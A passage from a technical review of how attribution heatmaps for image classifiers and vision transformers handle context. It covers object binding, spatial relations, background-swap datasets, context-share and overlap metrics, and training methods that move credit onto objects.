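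Some evidence suggests that transferred information does not dominate CAAP's maps. The deletion test removes pixels, not activations, so if a patch scored highly only because of information from other patches, deleting it should do little damage. Yet CAAP has the lowest deletion score on all four networks in the main comparison. Transfers within an object could still go unnoticed, because the pointing game counts any point on the object as correct. In the pointing results, DINOv2-L is the only network where CAAP's brightest point falls on the object less often than it does with pasted pixels. Object information in background patches could explain this, but each figure is uncertain by about four points and nobody has tested the explanation.

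A fuller test would copy activations from four runs instead of one. Let $F(c,s)$ be the class score after the region's activations, computed from region $c$ in surround $s$, have been copied into the blank image. Then

$$F(c,s) - F(c,s_0) - F(c_0,s) + F(c_0,s_0)$$

is the interaction present in the copied activations. It is 4 for the first network in the table and 0 for the third, so it separates a surround that changes the region's contribution from one that only adds information at the region's position. It is also 0 for the second network, because it misses interactions that occur in the class token. The simpler difference $F(c,s) - F(c,s_0)$ would show how much of a patch's CAAP score depends on its surroundings. The pasted pixels come close to the second term, except that they also let the blank patches respond to the pasted ones.

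*SAP-ViT* (2026), a classifier for medical images, bases its prediction on the patches in its last layer, then uses a trained module to trace the most important ones back to patches of the original image. The paper warns that this tracing is approximate and may not recover each patch's true causal contribution. The module looks for input patches that match what it infers from the output patch, and a patch could match well without having had much influence.

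### How transformers link patches into objects

The information a patch receives from its surroundings depends on which other patches the network links it to. Researchers call this linking *object binding*. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to judge whether two patches belong to the same object from their activations. The probe was right 90.2% of the time for DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". It was right only 76.3% of the time for a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

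In an image with several red cars, two of them exact copies, the probe increasingly separated the individual cars up to the middle layers, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. In another test with four copies of one car, the activations of matching patches differed in a consistent way from car to car. Since the pixels were identical, these differences must have come from the patches' positions or surroundings, but we can't determine which from this test alone.

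Binding is less complete than the 90% figure suggests. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the probe links two patches of the same object less reliably the farther apart they are. Accuracy on such pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. The probability of a link did not fall to zero with distance, but Singal suggests that the remaining probability partly reflects the object's class. At matched distances, the probe was about 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

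A map that shows only the effect on the class score may miss much of the network's information about how features are combined. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information a network's activations contain, such as whether an image has a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle. The class token contained less than half of it, while the full set of patches contained nearly all of it. CAAP reads its scores through the class token, so its map can't show links between patches that never reach that token.

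Attention can show where a patch gets its information. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri et al., 2026) studied eight transformers and compared pairs of patches within one object with pairs from two objects of the same category. Nearby patches tend to belong to the same object, so the study matched the distance and direction between patches across the two kinds of pair. In DINOv2, the attention weights of the best head ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 63.6% for the values, the content that attention passes on, and 56.3% for the patches' overall activations.

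Sabri and colleagues then pasted identical copies of a zebra into one scene and calculated the average location each patch attended to. Each copy's patches attended to their own region of the image. When they moved one copy, its region moved too, while the other copy's region barely changed. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports a related pattern in vision-language models, where certain heads attend mainly to the patches of the object the model is describing.

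To test whether they had found what directs this attention, Sabri and colleagues edited the query of a patch on person A in a single DINOv2 head. They replaced the part that directs attention to a location with the same part from a patch on person B. Across 215 scenes, attention shifted from A towards B, while random changes of the same size left it mostly where it was. Their formula predicted 82% of the variation in how far attention moved. This is better evidence than a picture of attention weights because it tests a prediction about what the head will do, but it explains only that head. Later heads that distinguish individuals still favoured person A, so the network as a whole had not reassigned the patch to person B.

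## Tasks decided by distance, orientation or an ambiguous figure

The same two objects can mean different things depending on how they are arranged. Someone wearing a stethoscope is probably a doctor, while someone touched by the end of one is probably a patient. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, use this example to argue that explanations of image models need to describe relations between objects, which heatmaps do not do.

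### From "where" to "how"

Tomaszewska and Biecek's main illustration is a pair of images with the same two triangles at different angles to each other, where the angle determines the class. They expect a heatmap to highlight both triangles in both images, which would give the same explanation for two different answers. Other researchers had already proposed moving from showing "where" the important features are to naming "what" they are, but here that would only add the words "two triangles". Tomaszewska and Biecek therefore want explanations of "how" the objects are arranged.

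They divide context into three kinds:

- Semantic context is the presence of other objects or parts. A blackboard suggests that a nearly empty room is a classroom, and wheels turn a shoe into a rollerblade.
- Spatial context includes distance, order, orientation and whether one object is inside another. It also includes the immediate neighbourhood of a region.
- Scale context is a reference for size. Without one, a silver hoop could be a ring or a bracelet.

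The triangles are a thought experiment, and whether the two maps would match depends on which output they explain. Let one triangle be the fixed region and the other its surround. Suppose the logit for the first class is 1 in the first arrangement, −1 in the second, and 0 if either triangle is missing. The interaction $I$ is then 1 in the first arrangement and −1 in the second, so the Shapley values of the triangles are (½, ½) and (−½, −½). The fixed triangle's score changes sign although its pixels stay the same, so a reader comparing the maps would see an effect of context.

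However, heatmaps usually explain the winning class. If the second class's logit is the negative of the first's, both maps become (½, ½), as Tomaszewska and Biecek predict. Taking absolute values has the same result. Even the signed maps would not show whether the angle, the distance or the order of the triangles mattered. This objection is stronger than the one that the sum and the product have identical maps, because it remains when maps are compared across surrounds.

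### Distance to a car and the orientation of a shape

Tomaszewska and Biecek tested existing explanation methods on two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which they fine-tuned on two tasks with little training data. One task was to classify the distance to the nearest vehicle into a range, such as 8 to 20 metres, using street photographs from the KITTI dataset. The other was to estimate the orientation of a simple shape from the dSprites dataset. They explained correct predictions with the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients.

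They judged the maps by eye and found them inaccurate, vague and hard to interpret. LIME highlighted the nearest vehicle, but its map did not show that the task depended on distance. LIME might produce the same map for a network trained to tell cars from planes. The map can fairly be criticized for leaving out distance, but this omission does not show that it is wrong about the network.

Neither task closely matches the triangles. A dSprites image contains one shape on an empty background, so the shape's orientation is not a relation between two objects. In the KITTI task, the relation is between a vehicle and the camera, which is not in the picture. The road and the horizon may help the network judge distance, but Tomaszewska and Biecek did not test this by altering them. They also did not say what a correct heatmap would look like for either task.

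A vague map may also accurately describe a network that has not learned the task well. Tomaszewska and Biecek call their networks' performance satisfactory and similar to earlier results. But both tasks come from a benchmark whose low-data version has only 1,000 training images per task, and *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024) warns that fine-tuning a whole network on so few images makes heavy overfitting more likely. Showing only correct predictions does not solve this problem, since a network can give the right answer for a poor reason.

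Controlled images can reveal how a network estimates distance. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, studied MonoDepth, a convolutional network that estimates the depth of every pixel. They cut cars out of KITTI photographs and pasted them into others as if they were up to three times as far away. In one set of images, they changed both the car's size and its vertical position, as would happen on a real road. In two other sets, they changed only the size or only the position.

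When only the car's position in the image changed, MonoDepth still estimated its distance, though it overestimated slightly and its errors varied more. When only the car's size changed, the estimate stayed the same. The network was therefore relying on the car's position, not its apparent size. A heatmap that highlighted the car would not show which of these cues the network used.

The surroundings matter too, because height in the image indicates distance only if the camera's tilt is known. Van Dijk and de Croon simulated tilt by cropping photographs at different heights. The horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map moved by about 0.71 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved, so the network corrected for only part of the tilt and its estimated distances to obstacles changed. These findings may not apply to the classifiers of Tomaszewska and Biecek, but the same edits could be used to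 test them.

### Two animals in one picture

A well-known drawing looks like a duck or a rabbit depending on which way the viewer thinks the animal is facing. In *Do you see what I see?*, Newen, Hinkamp and colleagues (2025) argue that a heatmap could be the same for either label. They used ChatGPT to generate over 200 pictures of one animal hidden in the body of another, which took roughly 150 prompts per usable picture. In every picture, the position of the eye or the direction of gaze distinguishes the two animals.

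The paper tests four explanation methods on these pictures and gives examples of failures. Grad-CAM had trouble separating the areas where the animals overlap. For a picture of a bear and a rabbit, integrated gradients marked the rabbit's head as evidence for "bear", and the maps for both labels marked the bear's face. PIP-Net, which explains a label by pointing to patches that resemble learned prototypes, matched cheetah fur to its prototypes for "eagle". ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts, picked out the dots on a bird's wings but did not find the eyes or the gaze.

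In a second experiment, Newen and colleagues fine-tuned five ImageNet classifiers on the pictures with and without added marks. An arrow from the eye in the direction of gaze, or a circle around the eye, raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Marks at random places gave no such benefit, so adding marks alone does not explain the gain. They counted either animal as a correct answer, and report the same pattern when only one was accepted.

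Newen and colleagues conclude that explanations should include concepts such as gaze. But the gain in accuracy from marking gaze is, if anything, a reason to doubt that the networks given unmarked images were using it. If they had already been using it well, marking it should have helped less. An explanation of those networks that left gaze out could therefore be correct, and ACE's failure to find gaze would then not be a flaw in the method.

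The experiment doesn't clearly show that gaze helps the marked networks either. Circling the eye worked better than drawing the arrow, and a circle near the eye was enough. When Newen and colleagues instead supplied the eye position and gaze as numbers just before the final classification step, accuracy did not detectably improve. The marks may only have shown the networks where the animal's head was. Circling an ear or a nose would test this better than placing a mark at random. LIME also highlighted the arrow, so the marks had become part of what the networks recognized. An explanation of a marked picture may therefore not apply to an unmarked one.

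The overlapping maps are also weak evidence of failure because fur that belongs to both animals can raise both logits, and a faithful method should then credit it in both maps. A person wants to know why one label beat the other, which depends on the difference between the two logits. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, subtracting one signed map from the other gives the map for that difference, and evidence that contributes equally to both logits cancels. Newen and colleagues compared the maps only by eye.

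Their pictures also do not test context, because the image stays the same while the label being explained changes. A test of context would keep the shared fur and change the rest of the picture until only one animal was plausible. The visual anagrams come closer to this, because each arrangement of the same pieces has one intended answer.

### Rules about parts and relations

One of the remedies that Tomaszewska and Biecek recommend is to add logical rules to a heatmap. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, did this with LIME and Aleph, a program that learns rules from examples:

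1. LIME selects the few regions that matter most for the prediction.
2. The program records each region's colour and its relations to the others, such as "left of" or "on".
3. For each relation, it swaps the two regions in the image and runs the network again.
4. Aleph looks for a rule that separates the arrangements the network accepts from those it rejects.

Swapping two regions tests their relation directly, because it keeps both regions and changes only their positions. Rabold and colleagues trained a network on small images of coloured squares to recognize a green square to the left of a blue one. From seven arrangements, Aleph recovered exactly that rule. A second network learned to recognize a tower with a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. For this network, Aleph found only that cyan had to be on top of something or, when one more region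 was included, that it had to be above blue.

The tower network was 98.7% accurate, so the incomplete rule probably reflects the method more than the network. Many rules can fit a set of only seven or eleven arrangements of one image. The method can also find only the relations its designers listed, and it depends on LIME to select the right regions first. Rabold and colleagues recognize that swapping two irregular parts of a photograph would leave visible seams.

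*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to photographs with a method called CoReX. It treats each filter in a convolutional network's last layer as a concept, uses relevance propagation to locate the concepts in each image, and works out their spatial relations. Aleph then learns rules that reproduce the network's labels. One rule for telling teapots from vases is that the spout is to the right of the handle, which covers only teapots that face right.

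The most relevant test used faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or shuffled. The rules gave the same label as the network on 99.8% of 500 test images. But the network had labelled all 500 correctly, so any rules that sorted the faces correctly would have scored just as well, even if they used different features from the network.

Finzel and colleagues therefore also switched off filters. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 without the filters they considered irrelevant. It fell to 0.67 when they also switched off the 31 filters that appeared in the rules. A network that classified every image as a normal face would also score 0.67 if the classes were equally common. The network clearly depended on some of those 31 filters, though switching off 31 other highly relevant filters would have been a useful comparison. In the teapot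 and tissue experiments, removing the filters in the rules made almost no difference.

These tests cover the concepts but not the relations. Switching off the filter for a mouth shows that the mouth matters, but not whether its position below the nose matters. The shuffled faces suggest that the network used the arrangement, unless shuffling left traces it could detect. They do not show that it used the particular relations in the rules.

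In a small study, four bird experts ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling species apart. They preferred rules combined with heatmaps to either alone. They also ranked official species descriptions highly, although these contain no information about the network. The ranking therefore measures how well an explanation describes birds, and a faithful explanation of a poor network would describe them badly.

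More recent rule-based methods have not clearly solved the problem of relations. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), NeSyViT replaces a vision transformer's classification layer with a layer of yes-or-no concepts and learns rules from those, so the rules describe a modified network. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a vision-language model to collect concepts for its rules, but limits these concepts to simple visual attributes because such models are less reliable at identifying relations.

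### Measuring whether a heatmap follows a relation

Tomaszewska and Biecek also call for numerical measures of spatial context to replace judgements by eye. In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) proposed one for vision-language models. They asked a model whether object B was left of, right of, above or below object A. They then centred a compass on A, found the direction with the most credit in the heatmap, and measured the angle between that direction and the actual direction of B.

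On three datasets, the best attribution method was off by 47° to 61° on average, compared with about 90° for a random map. A map that filled in B's bounding box was off by only 14° to 33°. As with the edge detector on noisy tetrominoes, the best score goes to a map that contains no information about the model. The measure also assumes that credit should lie in B's direction, but a model that compares B with A needs both and may also use other parts of the scene. Tan and colleagues therefore present the score as a description of heatmaps, not of what happens inside the model.

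Their second test is closer to the argument about triangles. They kept the image fixed and changed the answer being explained, for example from "left" to "right". The compass hardly changed, with a divergence of 0.004 between the compasses for opposite answers, where 0 means identical. Current heatmaps therefore give nearly the same picture for opposite relations, at least in this model.

This is better evidence than a handful of examples, but it does not prove that the maps are unfaithful. If the same two objects count for "left" and against "right", their credit for the two answers should be similar in strength and differ only in sign. One method Tan and colleagues tested explains the difference between two logits, which should help, but it then takes absolute values and loses the sign.

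### Probes and edited positions

The third remedy is to train probes on a network's activations. *SpaRRTa* (2026) provides a benchmark of synthetic scenes and trains probes to predict spatial relations in them from the activations of frozen vision models. It helps fill the gap that Tomaszewska and Biecek identified in 2024, when they knew of no such benchmark for pure vision models. However, the training and test images come from the same environments, so a probe could benefit from patterns specific to those environments.

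*From Edges to Depth* (2026) applied probes to a transformer trained only to classify images. Object boundaries were easiest to read from the fifth and sixth layers, and depth from the eighth. The study compared these results with those from a network with random weights, which helps separate what the transformer learned from what its architecture provides.

However, the experiments on counting squares showed that a network may not use the information a probe can read from it. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) adds a simple check for vision-language models by repeating the same question with a grey image. If accuracy stays the same, the model was relying on prior knowledge and not on the picture. The check does not identify which part of the picture supplied the relation.

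Editing the model's internal information about position gives a more specific answer. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) found that the direction from one object to another could be read from the difference between their activations. When two objects swapped places, copying image-patch activations between runs accounted for most of the change in the model's answer.

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the vision transformer's *position code*, the signal that encodes where each image patch lies, without changing any pixels. The transformer then processed each patch as if it were on the opposite side. With this change, three models gave the same answer as for an actually mirrored image on 84.3% to 93.2% of left–right questions. Mirroring only the positions passed to the language model changed at most 2.8% of answers, among questions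 that the model had answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored image.

Some of the effect comes from disruption, because with only two possible answers, any edit that disrupts the model's processing can produce the mirrored one. Shifting the code by half the image's width also flipped most answers. Cui and colleagues therefore randomly rearranged the code for images in which they could locate both objects. Rearrangements that reversed the objects' left–right order flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than those that preserved it. The order in the code therefore has its own effect on the answers, but a smaller one than the headline figures.

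This experiment comes closest to the "how" that Tomaszewska and Biecek want, because it identifies a source of the relation and tests the effect of changing that source. An ordinary heatmap doesn't score the position code separately. It can only assign the code's influence to the pixels of the patches, which the edit doesn't change.

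## Photographed objects moved to other backgrounds

Cutting an object out of a photograph and pasting it onto other backgrounds changes the context while keeping the object's pixels fixed. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a dataset for this called ImageNet-9. It sorts photographs from ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and includes several versions of each photograph:

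- Only-FG keeps the object and makes the background black.
- No-FG keeps the background and makes the object black.
- Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another photograph of the same class.
- Mixed-Rand puts it on a background from a random class.
- Mixed-Next gives every object of a class a background from the same wrong class.

Hoyer and colleagues designed the link between their digits and the backgrounds, but in these photographs researchers have to measure the link between object and background. Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and traces of the old one. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand share these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. One trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, and Xiao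 and colleagues could not explain why this gap was so much smaller. They also found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's.

Newer networks still have this weakness. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) places ImageNet objects on new scenes, textures and plain or noisy backgrounds. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) reports that a standard ResNet-50 has 74.8% accuracy on this benchmark, compared with 82.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

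None of these results establishes an interaction, because a background could simply add to the logit of its own class. Xiao and colleagues identified photographs that the network labelled correctly only when it had both the object and the original background, but two separate pieces of evidence that each fall short of the threshold would produce the same result. To test for an interaction, $I$ could be calculated from the original photograph, Only-FG and No-FG in ImageNet-9, plus a black image. The calculation would need logits instead of labels, and the black shape in No-FG would still reveal the object's outline.

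### The share of credit given to context

Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, examined how changing the background affects heatmaps. They used ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-CS, which keeps the original background but degrades it with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation. They included only photographs whose background covers more than 30% of the pixels, which left 3,602 from ImageNet-9 and 10,149 from ImageNet-CS. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five networks on ImageNet-9 photographs. The last column is the average over the five kinds of degradation.

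| | Original | Same class | Random class | Next class | Black | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| ResNet50, nine classes only | 95.8 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 72.2 | 84.5 | 90.4 |
| ResNet101 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 74.1 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| ViT (base) | 96.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 94.3 |

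Replacing the background lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 10 points on average, while degrading the original background lowered it by only 2.5 points. This is unsurprising, since a degraded background, such as a street in fog, still shows the same scene. Some of the larger drop must come from the pasting itself or from the unfamiliar scene, because accuracy fell by 6.3 points even when the new background suited the class.

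They produced heatmaps with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and three other methods. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently to locate objects more precisely. ScoreCAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. FullGrad combines gradients from every layer. Each heatmap explained the network's top prediction. With $A_u$ as the credit at pixel $u$, and $M_u$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the share of credit given to context is

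$$V_C = \frac{\sum_u A_u(1-M_u)}{\sum_u A_u}$$

This share can distinguish networks. With ScoreCAM, it was below 40% for ResNet50 and above 60% for the version trained on nine classes. This matches the accuracy results, where the gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds was 5.8 points for ResNet50 and 14.5 points for the nine-class version.

Among photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly, however, the context share stayed about the same whether the background was the original, from the same class or from a wrong class. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that dependence on context is fairly stable "irrespective of classification accuracy". Yet they report that misclassified photographs had a context share about 20% higher in ImageNet-9 and 10% higher in ImageNet-CS.

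Both findings can be true of the average over all photographs. ResNet50 misclassified 4.1% of the originals and 16.2% of the photographs with random backgrounds. Even if the share is 20 percentage points higher for misclassified photographs, the extra mistakes would raise the overall average by only about 2.4 points. The reason for the higher share is also hard to identify, because the correctly and incorrectly classified groups contain different photographs, and if the network classifies a bird as a fish, the heatmap explains the "fish" prediction.

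### Why the share barely changed

The choice of photographs may explain part of the result. The correctly classified set contains photographs that the network labelled correctly on every background, so it favours those in which context mattered least. Even a perfectly faithful method might show little change on these photographs.

Another possible explanation is that the methods miss the effect. In one example, ResNet50 gives a photograph of a sofa labels for its setting, such as "lakeside", but Grad-CAM highlights the sofa. The watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues also support this explanation, because the credit a watermark received depended much more on whether it was visible than on whether it had been linked to the class. When they inverted the colour encoding, adding the watermark lowered the pixel values in that area and, with most methods, the area's credit too.

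Adhikari and colleagues support this explanation by noting that black backgrounds still received over 30% of the credit, as did backgrounds of noise or average colour. They compare these backgrounds to suppressor variables, but a uniform black area cannot cancel a disturbance in the object. It is also unclear whether a black background should receive zero credit, since it lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 7.8 points and makes the object's outline unusually sharp. In addition, some cells in Grad-CAM's coarse grid cover both object and background. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give every black pixel zero credit, but only because those pixels match the baseline.

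Another explanation is that the network uses the new background as much as the old one, but the new background lowers the logit instead of raising it. Suppose an object adds 3 to the logit for "bird", its original background adds 2, and the new background subtracts 2. The logit falls from 5 to 1, but the context's share of the absolute credit is 40% with either background. This explanation works less well for Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, so its context share would fall from 40% to zero.

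Finally, a share may be the wrong measure, because dividing by the total has the same drawback as rescaling each heatmap separately. When the surround rises from 2 to 3 in the hand-solved models, the context's share of the Shapley values stays at 50% in the product model, even though the surround changes the region's contribution there. The share rises to 60% in the sum model, where the surround doesn't change the region's contribution.

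The share is also not adjusted for area. Adhikari and colleagues found similar shares for objects that fill 30% to 50% of the image and objects that fill less than 20%, and concluded that size has little effect on how a network uses context. If credit were spread evenly over the image, context would get 50% to 70% of it in the first group and over 80% in the second. Similar shares therefore mean that the heatmaps were more strongly concentrated on the small objects.

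One experiment could separate these explanations. It would include misclassified photographs, explain the logit of the true class on every background, and keep the raw, signed scores. It would also measure how that logit changes when the background is swapped or blanked out.

- If swapping the background changes the logit but not the raw scores, the methods miss the effect.
- If blanking out the new background changes the logit as much as blanking out the old one, the network uses both equally.
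- If the raw scores change in line with the logit while the share stays constant, the share is the wrong measure.

A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background does not predict the class, would be a useful control. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the versions that contain the object, so a faithful explanation method should attribute much less to context in this network. They showed heatmaps for two photographs that highlight more of the object, but did not score the heatmaps.

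### Scoring heatmaps by overlap with the object

Researchers often judge attribution methods by how much of the credit they assign to the object. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), for instance, reports that its method keeps most of the credit within the object's outline, while several other methods spread it into the background.

This comparison penalizes a heatmap that correctly shows reliance on the background. If 40% of an output came from the background, a faithful heatmap would score 0.6, while a copy of the object's outline would score 1 even though it contains no information about the network. Domeniconi and colleagues reject using a bird's outline as the correct heatmap because a network may also use the background.

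*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses overlap to test whether larger networks have better explanations. It applies five attribution methods to 11 networks, on photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. One of its measures is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the annotated area, where $K$ is the number of pixels in that area.

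In 90 comparisons of networks of different sizes, the largest network scored significantly higher than the smaller ones in 11. There was no significant difference in 48, and in the other 31 a smaller network matched or beat the largest. Pretraining raised the scores in 15 of 60 comparisons and lowered them in another 15.

The scores themselves are a reason for caution. A random ranking would on average score the same as the annotated area's share of the image, and many of the heatmaps did little better:

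| | Annotated share of image | Scores across networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 29% to 46% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 20% to 38% |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 1.4% | 1% to 3% |

For collapsed lungs, the networks ranked a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one 77% to 87% of the time. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the annotated area, though they note that small areas also make low overlap scores more likely. A noisy heatmap can get the same score as an accurate heatmap of a network that uses other cues, so overlap cannot show whether the networks use such cues.

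Their second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, keeps the signs and averages the share of positive credit inside the annotated area and the share of negative credit outside it. Methods that produce signed scores mostly came out near 0.5, the value for random credit. This measure also counts background evidence for the label as an error. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that relevant context may lie outside the annotated area.

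The study gives good reason to doubt that heatmaps from larger networks fit objects better, but it does not show whether those heatmaps are more faithful. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying both backgrounds alone and images with misleading backgrounds. So even perfectly faithful heatmaps would not necessarily overlap more with objects as networks get larger.

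### Training that moves credit onto the object

A network can also be trained to produce heatmaps that fit objects better. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours and rewarded it for keeping its Grad-CAM maps consistent when a scan was flipped or cropped. The training did not use the tumours' outlines.

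| | Ordinary training | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of credit on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps overlapped more with the tumours, but their scores on the faithfulness tests did not improve consistently. These scores are not strong evidence that faithfulness stayed the same, because the tests have the weaknesses already described and here they also compare two different networks. The scores do support Akter and colleagues' narrower point that better overlap should not count as proof of better faithfulness.

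For example, the ordinary network identified 95% of pituitary tumours, but the brightest point of its heatmap fell on the tumour only 7% of the time. Earlier research had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other information, such as the choice of brain slice. The heatmaps that missed the tumour may therefore have correctly shown what the network used.

Setpal and Liu try to change the network's use of context as well as its heatmaps. They start from HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In networks with a linear final layer, the heatmap's scores add up to the class's logit, apart from any constant term. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one class's heatmap can include contributions that don't affect the prediction. Setpal and Liu therefore subtract one class's heatmap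 from another's to explain why one scores higher.

Their training method, CR-CE, uses these differences. Let $C_{u,k}$ be the contribution of position $u$ to the true class's lead over class $k$, and let $O$ be the positions on the object. The loss for one image is

$$\log\sum_k \exp\Big(-\sum_{u\in O} C_{u,k} + \sum_{u\notin O}|C_{u,k}|\Big)$$

Ordinary training would use $-C_{u,k}$ everywhere. CR-CE instead counts every background contribution, whether positive or negative, as evidence for the wrong class, so training pushes these contributions towards zero. It requires object outlines only during training.

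They compared CR-CE with ordinary training and with five other methods that use heatmaps or object outlines. The table shows, in percent, the context's share of the heatmap and the accuracy on new combinations of object and background. It leaves out one method, ABN, for which they report results only with finer heatmaps. Waterbirds contains images of birds on land or water, and Spawrious contains generated images of dogs in various places.

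| | Waterbirds, share | Waterbirds, accuracy | Spawrious, share | Spawrious, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 42 | 45 | 82 |
| GALS | 36 | 54 | 28 | 79 |
| EBL | 56 | 51 | 21 | 81 |
| CFA | 17 | 73 | 43 | 82 |
| Context Masking | 22 | 62 | 48 | 78 |
| CR-CE | 13 | 73 | 15 | 87 |

CR-CE has the lowest context share and the highest accuracy on both datasets, although CFA comes very close on Waterbirds. In the other rows, a lower share does not always accompany higher accuracy. EBL, which penalizes positive credit on the background, raised the context's share on Waterbirds but improved accuracy. On Spawrious, it halved the share without improving accuracy.

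A low share is weak evidence by itself, because CR-CE trains the network to produce it. Setpal and Liu prove that a position with zero contribution in every class comparison has no influence on the prediction. This holds for positions in the last convolutional layer, but each of those has a receptive field much larger than its own cell, so background pixels can still influence the prediction through positions on the object. Setpal and Liu say that their method does not suit vision transformers because attention mixes information between patches, but convolution also mixes information over shorter distances.

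The accuracy figures are better evidence, since they come from changing the image. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose by 31 points on new combinations of bird and background but fell by about 4 points on familiar ones. On ImageNet-BG, the context's share fell from 32% to 15%, but accuracy rose by only one point.

Another test used Hard-ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong context, and covered the objects with grey. After ordinary training, the network still identified the covered object 82% of the time. After CR-CE, this fell to 50%, or 46% when the grey area was a rectangle that also hid the object's shape. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. CR-CE made the network rely less on context, but the rest of the image was still often enough to identify the object.

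### Plant diseases and their backgrounds

Photographs of diseased leaves often share a background within a class, so a network can learn to recognize the background. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) reports 98.97% accuracy on full photographs, 96.62% on leaves alone and 23.58% on backgrounds alone. Guessing would give 6.7%. The paper attributes 76.2% of the network's predictive capability to the leaf, based on the drop in accuracy when the leaf is missing.

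That percentage does not reliably divide credit between the leaf and the background. Removing the background instead lowers accuracy by only 2.4% of its original value, so the two drops together account for less than four fifths of the accuracy. With accuracy as the output, the interaction is $98.97 - 96.62 - 23.58 + 6.7$, or about −14.5 points. Almost all of this is unavoidable because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and without an interaction the separate gains from leaf and background would bring it to over 113%. The figure is therefore weak evidence about interactions in the logits. Parts of the leaf's outline may also have remained in the background images.

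*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) tested whether Grad-CAM could explain errors on photographs from a different dataset. The researchers expected the image border to score higher for incorrect predictions, but relative to its area it scored 0.875 for correct predictions and 0.765 for incorrect ones. They treat this reversal as a fundamental problem for Grad-CAM, but with six predictions in each group and a p-value of 0.462, the test does not establish a difference in either direction. A network could also rely on the background equally whether its prediction is right or wrong.

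More compact heatmaps are not necessarily better for images of leaves either. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++ gave more compact heatmaps than Grad-CAM, but that Grad-CAM's broader heatmaps did better in its faithfulness analysis.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, explained individual units instead of making heatmaps. They gave networks small patches of farm photographs and searched for logical descriptions of the patches that activated each unit. Most patches contained little or none of the plant. Of the 48,013 links they tested between a unit and a visual property, 27.4% held up on new images.

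This rate did not follow the networks' reliance on context. It was 40.5% for sugarcane, where earlier tests had found moderate reliance, and 19.2% for cassava, where they had found high reliance. There is little reason to expect them to match, because a unit can respond to a texture that the network hardly uses to choose a label. The experiment also enlarged the patches to fill the whole input, so it does not test how a background changes the response to a plant in front of it.

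## A marker that helps in weak contexts and hurts in strong ones

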